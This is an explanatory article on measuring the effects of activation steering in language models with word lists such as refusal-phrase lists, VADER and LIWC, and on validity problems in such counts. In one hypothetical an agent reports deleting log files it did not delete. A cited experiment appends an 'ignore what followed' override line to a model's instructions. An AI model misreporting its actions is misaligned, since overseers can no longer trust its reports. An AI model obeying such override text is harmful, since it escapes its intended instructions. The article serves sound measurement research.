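# Can word counts show that steering changed a language model's behavior?

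## Steering, word lists and what counts as a change in behavior

Activation steering, or steering, changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it writes. The user's prompt stays the same, and so do the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Researchers steer models to refuse more or fewer requests, sound angry, double-check their reasoning or stay on a topic. They often count words to check whether the steering worked. For example, they compare how often the model writes "I cannot", "wait" or words from a list of cheerful adjectives when it answers the same prompts with and without steering. These counts are evidence about the model's wording, but it is harder to say whether they are also evidence about its behavior. Psychologists were worrying about versions of this question decades before language models existed.

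### What steering does to a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers, or activations, called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, this list has 1,600 entries. Each layer of the network reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The model picks its next token based on the list after the last layer, so editing the list at an earlier layer can change the text.

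The usual edit is an addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $h'$ is what the remaining layers receive. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the unsteered baseline, and a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always takes its most probable next token, so any difference between two runs on the same prompt comes from $\alpha$ alone.

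The vector itself usually comes from a difference of means. Researchers collect a set $P$ of texts that show the target behavior and a set $N$ of texts that do not, run both through the model, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, two cheerful sentences produce (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average to (4, 1). Two gloomy ones produce (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives $v$ = (3, −1). If the model's current activation is $h$ = (2, 2), steering at $\alpha$ = 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 1.5), and steering at $\alpha$ = 2 changes it to (8, 0), which is well outside the range the four sentences produced. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues,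 2024) reports that steering real models too strongly sometimes produces nonsense.

Very little data can be enough to change a model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A later method, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs of prompts and adds the vector at every position of the response. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares the two methods.

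A difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets, intended or not. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) warn in *AutoLexSteer* that the sets often differ in length, syntax, shared words and answer format as well as in the intended concept. If every cheerful sentence contains "great", part of $v$ may be a push toward writing "great". Anyone who scores the output by counting cheerful words will have trouble telling that push from a more cheerful tone.

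### Scoring a response with a word list

A lexicon, also called a dictionary, is a fixed list of words or phrases that researchers take as signs of a behavior, emotion or topic. A lexicon score is any number they compute from matches to the list. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence café review and the model writes:

> I cannot stay away from here: the soup is horrible, but the bread is good and the cake is great.

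The simplest score is the share of words in a text that are on a chosen list. For example, a 20-word text that contains two words from a list of positive words, such as "good" and "great", scores 10%.

A weighted sum adds up the ratings of the listed words in a text. If "good" is rated 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, a sentence that contains each of them once and no other rated words scores 2.5.

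A yes/no match checks only whether a response contains any listed phrase. If the list of refusal phrases includes "I cannot", a response containing those words counts as a refusal even when the model hasn't refused anything.

Two ready-made tools are common. One is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC, pronounced "Luke"), which sorts words into categories and reports the percentage of a text in each. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a version with almost 4,500 words in 76 categories, including 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. LIWC ignores intensity, so "exceptional" and "okay" count the same. Some of its scores are also only loosely related to the plain meaning of the words. For example, *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used a version whose summary scores include Clout, which estimates a writer's social standing, largely from their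 choice of pronouns.

VADER is Hutto and Gilbert's own tool, and the ratings in the café example come from it. Ten people rated each candidate word, emoticon or slang term from −4 to +4, and the final list has a little over 7,500 items. Five rules adjust the ratings for exclamation marks, capital letters, modifiers such as "extremely", negation shortly before a rated word, and the word "but". The rule for "but" halves the ratings before it and raises those after it by 50%. In the café sentence, this gives −1.25 for the soup and 7.5 for the bread and cake, so the total rises from 2.5 to 6.25. VADER then rescales the total to a number between −1 and 1.

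### What steering researchers count, and why

Word counts are most straightforward when steering targets a topic. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL toward weddings and checked whether each completion contained any of nine words such as "bride", "marry" and "honeymoon". More than 90% of completions contained at least one when they steered at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

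For sentiment and emotion, Konen and colleagues ran VADER on steered answers to 49 questions that invite an opinion, and plotted the average score against steering strength. More recent work tends to use word lists as a secondary measure. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) uses VADER to check the results of a trained emotion classifier. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the share of words on a profanity list alongside human ratings of text steered toward anger.

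Refusal studies mostly use the yes/no match. The list in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) has 22 entries, including "i cannot", "as an ai", "sorry" and "illegal". A match anywhere in the response counts as a refusal, so the list would flag the café review. The paper describes the list as an easy-to-compute signal for estimating the steering direction and as a baseline for cross-validation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scores refusals with a similar list.

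Then there are reasoning markers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Hmm" and go back over a step, which researchers call backtracking. The scores for it vary a good deal:

- *The Value Axis* (2026) marks a whole response as backtracking if any of 13 phrases appears.
- *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses the fraction of words that are "wait" or "hmm".
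- *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks at the probability the model gives to a backtracking word right after it proposes an answer.

These measures can easily disagree. A 5,000-word response with a single "Wait" counts as backtracking under the yes/no rule but scores only 0.02% on the fraction. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports matches per 1,000 tokens, and "Wait" alone accounts for 87% of the matches for its list of reversal phrases. The researchers call the count "a surface measure", say they have not yet checked it against hand labels, and use it only to compare conditions.

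The main reason to count words is that it takes very little computing time. Hutto and Gilbert report that VADER processes a collection of texts in a fraction of a second on a laptop, where more complex models of the time could take hours. Speed matters because steering experiments produce a lot of text, since nobody knows the right layer or strength in advance. Wang and colleagues, for example, tried 32 layers and ten strengths on one model, which makes 320 combinations. A word list is also transparent, because a skeptical reader can check its entries and object to any of them. It is reproducible too, because the same text gets the same score every time. A commercial model used as an LLM judge (a language model that rates another model's responses) may score the same text differently later, because its provider can change it without notice. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives reproducibility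 as one reason for detecting refusals by string matching, along with an earlier check of the method against human annotation.

Word counts are also good at showing that something has changed. Dima and colleagues compared the distributions of LIWC, VADER and other text features in samples from different models, and could tell the models apart with a standard statistical test. This is a sound use of word counts because the conclusion is only that the texts come from different distributions. Researchers who study steering, however, usually want to show which behavior changed and in which direction.

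### Vocabulary, meaning and action

"The output changed" can mean at least three things, and it is possible to change each while leaving the others alone.

Steering can change a model's wording without changing whether it refuses. For example, a model might respond to a request it should decline with "I can't help with that" before steering and "That's a request I'll have to turn down" after it. Both answers mean the same thing, but a word list built around "I can't" matches only the first, so counting matches would wrongly suggest that steering removed a refusal.

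Steering could change the meaning of an answer without changing its word counts. Asked about a medicine, the unsteered model might answer "It is safe for adults but not for children", and the steered model "It is safe for children but not for adults". Both answers use the same words in a different order, so any score that counts single words is identical for both. The model's behavior is also the same in the ordinary sense that it answers the question both times, but the change in meaning could hurt someone.

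A model's actions can change while its reply stays the same. Suppose a model with access to a computer is told to delete some old log files. In two runs it reports "Done, I deleted the old logs," but it issued the delete command in only one of them. No word list applied to the replies can distinguish the two runs, so someone has to check the files.

A model can write "I'm sorry" and then supply everything the user asked for, so a refusal phrase doesn't always mean the model refused. Counting these phrases probably seems natural because text and action are harder to separate for a chatbot without tools, which can refuse only by writing a refusal.

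Which kind of change matters depends on the target behavior. If the steering was meant to reduce swearing, the target is more or less vocabulary itself, and the share of words on a profanity list comes close to measuring it directly. Sentiment is mostly about meaning. Refusal is an action, and so is backtracking if the claim is that the model actually revised a step. For these behaviors, a word count is an indirect measure, and researchers need to show that it tracks the behavior well.

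### How good is the stand-in?

A construct is the thing researchers want to measure, such as a model's tendency to refuse. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is meant to measure. It often gets little attention in work on language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity.

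In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that a new measure needs two kinds of evidence. One is convergent validity, which is agreement with other accepted measures of the same thing. For example, a refusal count should rise and fall with human judgments of refusal. Campbell and Fiske require the other measure to use a clearly different method, because agreement between near-identical methods shows only that a measurement is reliable. Agreement between two lists of refusal phrases is therefore weak evidence that either list measures refusal, because both may make the same mistakes.

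A measure has discriminant validity if it stays the same when only something else changes. If steering makes a model apologize more but it still answers every question, a count of refusal words that includes "sorry" will rise, so the count lacks discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of this problem is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with a test of general mental alertness in a similar format. There was therefore no good reason to think that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

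Another, more direct way to check a yes/no score is to have people label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the scores. The counts below are invented.

| | List flags it | List does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, according to readers | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Not a refusal | 12 | 138 | 150 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are refusals, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Recall is the share of refusals that the list flags, 36 of 50, or 72%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-refusals that the list flags, 12 of 150, or 8%. The café review would be one of those 12.

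The word list counts 48 refusals, close to the true figure of 50, even though 26 of the 200 labels are wrong, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. They will no longer do so once steering changes the number of refusals. If steering cuts the true figure from 50 to 10 while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the list flags about 7 of the 10 refusals and about 15 of the 190 other responses, roughly 22 in all. Refusals have fallen by 80%, but the count has fallen by only a little over half, and about two in three flags are wrong. Even this example favors the word list, because it assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the list makes errors at the same rates on steered and unsteered text.

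## From a changed word count to changed behavior: the argument and its premises

Suppose a list of refusal phrases flags 37% of a model's responses without steering and 23% with it. A researcher concludes that steering made the model refuse less often. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The lexicon score differs between steered and unsteered text.
2. The score tracks the target behavior in this kind of text.
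3. It tracks the behavior equally well with and without steering.
4. Steering doesn't move the listed words by some other route.

Therefore, steering changed the behavior. The counts themselves can establish only the first premise, so the other three need separate evidence.

### What a difference in the score establishes

A score can differ by luck because a model that samples its words writes something new each time. Trying many settings makes a chance difference more likely to turn up. Testing 320 combinations of layer and strength at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 16 "significant" differences even if steering did nothing. A researcher can fix the layer and strength before collecting the test data, or use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.00016.

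With these precautions, a changed score shows that the distribution of the model's output changed. Dima and colleagues also measured how small a change such a test can detect. They mixed text from two OpenAI models in different proportions and compared the batches with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, not only a difference in their averages. The best single feature was each text's word count. With 11,000 texts per batch, it separated 97% of the pairs of batches that differed in 3% of their texts. VADER scores separated every pair at a 5% difference but none at 3%.

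A change in length is a good sign that a model's behavior has changed, but it could accompany almost any change in behavior. Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to get from detecting a change to describing it. They had Llama 3 70B write reviews of imaginary books under three sets of standing instructions, 3,000 reviews for each. One set was plain, and the other two ended with an extra line that told the model to ignore what followed, then said it was either the "brightest and happiest" or the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The test distinguished all three batches. However, the average VADER sentiment score was 0.584 for the plain instructions, 0.480 for the happy ones and 0.420 for the sad ones. A developer who saw only the drop from 0.584 to 0.480 would be unlikely to guess that the model had been told it was happy.

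This doesn't prove that VADER was wrong, because an instruction to ignore an instruction could have many effects. But one sample review from the happy batch calls a novel about "a family's dark past" masterful, so a review can contain gloomy words and still be positive. Dima and colleagues point out that their method can detect a changed model but can't determine why an application built on it behaves differently.

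Steering researchers have the advantage of knowing the cause, since they added the vector themselves and kept everything else fixed. But they can't tell from the count which effect the vector had. They can have good evidence that the vector caused a change in the output and still be guessing when they say it reduced refusals.

### Whether the score tracks the behavior

Refusal counts are often used as a proxy for safety, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* points out that a response can avoid every refusal phrase without providing anything harmful. For example, a steered model asked how to pick a lock might ramble about the history of locks. The refusal count would fall by one even though the response doesn't explain how to pick a lock.

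A word list gives the same count every time it is run on the same text, but that is little evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, whose senders had also filled in a survey about their concerns. A language model scored each submission five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainable AI. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement between repeated ratings) above 0.99, but the scores' correlations with the survey answers were only 0.029 to 0.176.

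The survey isn't ground truth either. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina think that the scores captured how prominently a concern appeared in a text, while the survey captured how strongly the sender reported feeling it. Both may be worth measuring, but it is a problem when a researcher measures one and draws conclusions about the other. This is easy to do with steering, where a researcher might find that the model writes more angry words and conclude that it is more hostile to the user.

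The words "in this kind of text" also matter. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) notes that Perspective, a toxicity classifier developed for social media comments, performs much worse on news. A refusal list that worked on one model's answers to harmful requests may likewise fail on another model's answers, or on the same model's answers to medical questions. So the sample that people label to check the list has to come from the same model and the same kinds of prompts as the text being counted.

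### The same errors with and without steering

Even a good validation sample usually leaves a gap if it contains only unsteered text. The comparison also requires measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal definition, which the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993. Let $X$ be the score, $\xi$ the true level of the trait and $g$ the group. The score is invariant if

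$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, once we know the true level of the trait, the group should tell us nothing more about the score. For a yes/no refusal list, with steered and unsteered responses as the groups, this comes down to the equal error rates mentioned earlier. Without invariance, as *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* explains, a difference between groups may arise because the score measures different things in each.

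A little algebra shows how much damage unequal errors can do. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $r$ the list's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $m$ the share of responses it flags. The list flags a fraction $r$ of the refusals and a fraction $f$ of everything else:

$$m = rp + f(1-p)$$

The invented table in the previous section had $p$ = 0.25, $r$ = 0.72 and $f$ = 0.08, which gives $m$ = 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24, or 48 flags in 200 responses. Epidemiologists know this relationship from screening tests, which make the same two kinds of errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply the relationship, and a 1978 method for correcting the flagged share, to LLM judges.

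Now write 0 for the unsteered condition and 1 for the steered one. Rearranging the equation gives $m = f + (r-f)p$ in each condition, so

$$m_1 - m_0 = (r_1-f_1)p_1 - (r_0-f_0)p_0 + (f_1-f_0)$$

Adding and subtracting $(r_1-f_1)p_0$ and collecting terms gives

$$m_1 - m_0 = \underbrace{(r_1-f_1)(p_1-p_0)}_{\text{change in behavior}} + \underbrace{p_0(r_1-r_0)}_{\text{change in recall}} + \underbrace{(1-p_0)(f_1-f_0)}_{\text{change in false alarms}}$$

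Only the behavior term contains a change in refusals. The factor $r_1-f_1$ shrinks that change because an imperfect list misses some of it. The recall term appears when steering makes refusals harder or easier for the list to recognize. The false-alarm term appears when steering puts more or fewer listed phrases into responses that aren't refusals.

If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the last two terms are zero. The change in the count then understates the change in refusals, as in the previous section's example, but it has the right sign as long as the list flags refusals more often than other responses. A researcher who only wants to know whether refusals went up or down could still use the count.

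If the error rates move, even the sign is unsafe. Suppose the model refuses 40% of requests in both conditions and the false-positive rate is 2% in both. Without steering, the list has a recall of 90%. Steering makes the model more likely to refuse in words that the list doesn't cover, and recall falls to 55%. The flagged shares are

$$m_0 = 0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.372$$

$$m_1 = 0.55 \times 0.40 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.232$$

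The count drops from 37.2% to 23.2%, although the model refuses just as often as before. The recall term, 0.40 × (−0.35) = −0.14, accounts for the whole drop. Even a researcher who corrected both shares with the error rates from unsteered text would conclude that refusals had fallen from 40% to about 24%. A larger sample would not help. With 1,000 responses in each condition, the drop is already about seven standard errors, so it would pass any ordinary significance test.

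The flagged share can also fall when the true refusal rate rises. If steering raised the true rate from 40% to 50% while recall fell as before, the flagged share would drop to 28.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real reversal of this kind. Two LLM judges scored two models' answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. Gemma 3 was actually more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw judgments put Gemma behind by 12.7 points with one judge and 11.5 with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. Correcting the scores with a single set of error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Only a method that used human labels for each model separately recovered the right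 direction with any confidence, and it overestimated Gemma's lead.

Two different models may well differ more than one model does with and without weak steering, so weak steering won't necessarily cause errors this large. This reasoning doesn't apply to strong steering. When *Look Before You Steer* compared a refusal list with an independent judge, agreement fell to 50% at the highest steering strength.

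A classifier with high overall accuracy can still produce misleading results. TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran Perspective on 448,000 news-site comments that people had already labeled. It was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments too often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used its labels to study what predicts toxicity, the number of likes had a small negative effect, which disappeared when they used the human labels. Errors that vary with what is being compared can bias a result in any direction, and the researchers say this applies to dictionaries too. In their review of 48 studies that used text classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

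*To Check or Not to Check?*, a critique of a checklist for analyzing questionnaires, argues that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Something that shifts every item equally would go unnoticed, so invariance isn't enough to make a measurement valid. Nor is it required, because a question may reasonably work differently for men and women, and researchers may want to keep that difference.

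The equation partly supports this. A fall in recall and a rise in false alarms can cancel, leaving the comparison intact even though neither error rate is invariant, but researchers shouldn't rely on that. Unlike psychologists who study a hidden trait such as self-concept, steering researchers can usually read a response and decide whether it is a refusal. They can therefore label a sample from each condition, at each strength they report, and compare the error rates directly instead of assuming invariance or inferring it from patterns in the scores.

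### When steering raises the listed words directly

A steering vector can also raise a word's probability without doing much else. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the residual stream by a large matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a number for each token, its logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. If researchers add the steering vector just before this step, then, leaving aside a rescaling that most models apply first,

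$$W_U(h + \alpha v) = W_U h + \alpha W_U v$$

Steering changes each token's logit by $\alpha$ times the dot product of the token's row and the vector. In the toy model of the previous section, the cheerful vector was (3, −1). If the row for "great" is (0.5, 0), steering at $\alpha$ = 1 adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to its logit. This increase is the same whether the user asked about a holiday or a funeral.

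An extra 1.5 logits multiplies a word's odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, if the other logits don't change, so a probability of 0.2% becomes about 0.9%. If the word is equally likely at every position in a 300-token response, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 45% to 93%. A yes/no match would therefore record a large effect from a small increase in one word's probability at each position.

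In practice, researchers mostly steer at earlier layers, where the later layers can respond to the addition. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the logits in that case as

$$y(\alpha) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

Here LN is the rescaling, and $R(\alpha)$ is the total change that adding $\alpha v$ causes in the later layers' outputs. The term $\alpha v$ itself still reaches the output because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. A higher count could therefore come from the direct effect of $\alpha v$, from changed processing in the later layers, or from both.

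They also prove that $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded as the steering strength grows, so the direct push eventually outweighs everything else. In the limit, the model's next-word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most probable next words for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter", and those for "depression" included "sadness" and "despair". An emotion lexicon would count many words in such text, even as the text depends less on what the user asked. Between no steering and this extreme, the probabilities of most words rise and then fall, while a few words come to hold most of the probability. So a word in the lexicon can become rarer as the push gets stronger, and a falling count doesn't mean that the vector has stopped working.

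Before generating any text, researchers can check for a direct push by seeing which tokens' rows the vector matches best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a version of this check on prompts with one-word answers. Across three models, the match between the vector and the target word correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with how much steering raised the word's probability. If the best matches are in the lexicon, researchers have reason to suspect the count.

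This check can only raise suspicion, though. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the best matches for a steering vector are often words related to the target behavior. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), a vector trained to improve math reasoning matched words about checking steps and validating results. A vector that makes a model check its work might match much the same words as one that only makes it write "check."

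Making a word more likely can itself change a model's behavior, because the model reads its own output as it writes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to improve a Qwen model's math and added it at the last layer, where no later layer could process it. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. A Llama model showed a weaker effect with "Step". Boosting "Wait" could plausibly work the same way, by leading the model to reconsider a step it would otherwise have kept. But Sinii and colleagues' evidence for better reasoning was the accuracy, since a count of "To" would have shown only that the model began more answers with that word.

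If steering only adds refusal phrases to ordinary answers by directly promoting their words, labeled samples would reveal this through a higher false-positive rate. If the steered text is unlabeled, a control can help. Researchers can raise the logits of the listed words in the unsteered model until its word count matches the steered model's. If readers can tell that the steered model refuses more often and the control doesn't, the vector did more than promote a few words. If they can't tell the two apart, the word count isn't evidence that the vector did anything more.

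## Frequent words, repeated words and the length of the text

A lexicon may contain hundreds of words, but a handful of them usually decide the score. Let $p_w$ be the fraction of a text's words that are the word $w$, and let $s_w$ be the weight of that word in the lexicon. In a simple share, $s_w$ is 1 for every listed word and 0 for the rest. The score, and the difference between steered text (1) and unsteered text (0), are then

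$$S = \sum_w s_w\, p_w \qquad\qquad S_1 - S_0 = \sum_w s_w\,(p_{w,1} - p_{w,0})$$

A word changes the score by its weight times the absolute change in its frequency, so a small percentage change in a common word can outweigh a large one in a rare word. Suppose a model uses "good" 8 times per 1,000 words and "overjoyed" 0.05 times, and both words have a weight of 1. If steering makes "good" 10% more common, the score rises by 0.8 matches per 1,000 words. If steering doubles the use of "overjoyed", the score rises by 0.05. The change in "good" counts 16 times as much, although the doubling is probably better evidence of a change in mood. Weighting words by their sentiment ratings doesn't help much. Even if "good" keeps its VADER rating of 1.9 and "overjoyed" gets the maximum of 4, "good" still contributes over seven times as much.

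Such lopsided cases are common in ordinary text. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third appears a third as often, and so on. If the words in a 400-word lexicon followed this pattern exactly, the top three would account for 28% of all matches.

Common neutral words shrink the effect of other words on a score that averages over every rated word. In *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network*, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) built LabMT, a list of 10,222 frequent English words, each rated by 50 people from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). The list includes "the" and "of", which have ratings near the neutral 5. If such words make up 90% of a text, a one-point rise in the average rating of the other words raises the score by only 0.1. Dodds and colleagues therefore drop words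 with ratings close to 5 before averaging.

### Three words in a billion tweets

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, show how much a few common words can distort lexicon scores. They scored over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with several lexicons to get a score for each US county. They checked these scores against 1.73 million Gallup survey responses from the same years about life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness. The comparison included the 1,208 counties that had at least 300 survey respondents and enough tweets.

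Counties whose tweets had more positive words were slightly less happy and less satisfied with life. LIWC's positive-emotion score correlated at −0.21 with life satisfaction and −0.13 with happiness, and LabMT's score at −0.27 and −0.07. LIWC's negative-emotion words correlated with well-being in the expected direction, as did a shorter list of less ambiguous positive words.

Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about 25% of LIWC's positive matches, and people in less happy and poorer counties used them more. When Jaidka and colleagues removed these words, the correlation with happiness changed sign, from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT also changed the sign of its correlation, from −0.07 to 0.16.

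The repaired score is still poor, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between counties. Jaidka and colleagues found the misleading words by checking them against the same surveys, so we would expect some improvement. Models they trained directly on the tweets and survey answers reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, though these models had the advantage of learning from the outcome they were predicting.

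A steered chat model's positive-word score can depend just as heavily on a few words, and the frequency of those words may change for reasons other than mood. For example, a vector that stops a model from opening its answers with "Great question!" would lower the score even if the rest of each answer stayed just as cheerful.

The negative correlations don't carry over to steering experiments. Jaidka and colleagues attribute much of the problem to regional and economic differences in how people use words. Counties differ in income, age and dialect, while steered and unsteered responses come from one model answering the same prompts. When the researchers scored 2,321 individual Facebook users instead of counties, LIWC's positive words correlated with well-being at 0.04, which is too weak to be useful but not negative. And if a steering researcher only wants to know how positive a text is, "good"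 could be a reasonable sign of that. Deleting "lol", "love" and "good" from a lexicon is therefore not a general fix, and researchers have to find out which words dominate in their own model's output.

### One message, thousands of times

A word can also dominate a score because a single source keeps repeating it. In 2010, the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a study of messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers around September 11, 2001. The collection contained 573,000 records and 6.4 million words, according to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010). The researchers counted emotion words with LIWC and concluded that people had grown steadily angrier, with almost ten times as much anger at the end of the day as at the start.

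Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the individual messages for LIWC's anger words and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages to one pager. Each was an automated instruction to reboot a computer and contained the word "CRITICAL", which is on LIWC's anger list. The messages began at 11:42 a.m. and by 3:30 p.m. were arriving steadily, at about 46 every five minutes. Other traffic was falling by then, so their share of all messages kept growing, to about one in six by the end.

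Without that pager, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20. Messages sent after the first attack still contained about twice as many anger words as those sent before it, but the rise through the rest of the day was no longer significant. Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) replied to the criticism in *Automatic or the people?*. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes them as accepting that the pager's messages had distorted their result for anger, but not those for sadness or anxiety.

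Steered models can produce the same pattern, because strong steering sometimes makes a model repeat a phrase until it reaches its length limit. Suppose 50 responses of 300 words contain three anger words each, a share of 1%. One of them then adds "I am furious" 200 times. That response now has 203 anger words in 900, or 22.6%. The average share across the 50 responses rises to 1.4%. If the researcher pools all the words before dividing, the share more than doubles, to 2.2%. The count from a yes/no match would hardly change, since one response can add at most one to it.

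Loops of this kind occur in real steering data. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happened when it processed the question "what are you?", and steered it toward introspective language. Under the more neutral of two prompts, steering raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.84 to 16.59. The steered figure excludes nine of the 50 steered runs, which had fallen into long loops, because "the looping itself inflates the count". Excluding them was the cautious choice, but it only reduced the effect from 0.65 to 0.62 standard deviations.

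Pury could discard the faulty computer's pager messages because they had nothing to do with anyone's mood, but in a steering experiment the vector may well have caused the loops. A model breaking down in 18% of runs is itself a result, so a researcher who drops those runs should report how many there were. It also helps to count each distinct sentence only once. If the rise in anger words then disappears, most of it came from repetition.

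### How length changes the score

Longer responses give a yes/no match more chances to go wrong. Suppose every word in an ordinary, non-refusing answer has probability $q$ of starting a false match, like "I cannot" in the café review. If the matches are independent, the false-positive rate for an answer of $n$ words is

$$f(n) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ = 0.0005, the list flags 4.9% of 100-word answers and 39% of 1,000-word answers. A vector that only made answers ten times longer, from 100 words to 1,000, would therefore appear to add 34 percentage points of refusals. Even going from 200 words to 400 raises the rate from 9.5% to 18.1%. Real matches tend to cluster, so the exact figures will differ, but the false-positive rate can easily change between conditions even if the list stays the same. Researchers can reduce the problem by searching only the first 100 words, say, of every response,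 though they will miss refusals that come later.

Dividing a word's count by the length of the text can also mislead, because the share falls when the model writes more, even if the count stays the same. In "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the word "sorry" is one word in eight, or 12.5%. If steering makes the model add a 72-word explanation, the share drops to 1.25%, although the model apologizes and refuses as before.

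VADER doesn't divide by length at all. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the version that comes with NLTK, a Python library for text analysis. It rescales the total of the adjusted ratings, $s$, to

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

A mildly positive sentence with a total of 2 scores 0.46. Ten such sentences in a row have a total of 20 and score 0.98, although none is more enthusiastic than the first. Doubling the total to 40 raises the score only to 0.995. Extra length can therefore look like extra enthusiasm when answers are short, and a real change in tone may barely change the score when they are long.

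The code describes itself as a scorer for sentences, and some of its rules make little sense for anything longer. The rule for "but" applies to the whole text, so one "but" in the opening sentence of a 500-word answer raises the rating of every listed word after it by half. Repeated words are worse. For each word, the code looks up the position of its first appearance and uses the context it finds there. Take this short review:

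> The soup was not good. The bread was good and the cake was good.

The code treats all three uses of "good" as negated because the first one follows "not". The review scores −0.74, but would score 0.53 if the code used the right context for each word. Splitting a response into sentences, scoring each one and averaging the results avoids most of these errors and stops the total from growing with the length of the response.

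### Words that hardly ever appear

Rare words have little influence on a combined score, but researchers sometimes count one on its own because it seems especially revealing. Most of the counts are then zero. If a model writes "shimmer" once in every ten responses on average, about 90% of responses don't contain it, and 70 responses contain about seven uses. If steering doubled the rate, there would be about 14. That difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so a real doubling could easily go unnoticed. The true standard error is larger still, because a model that has written "shimmer" once is more likely to write it again, which makes the counts more variable.

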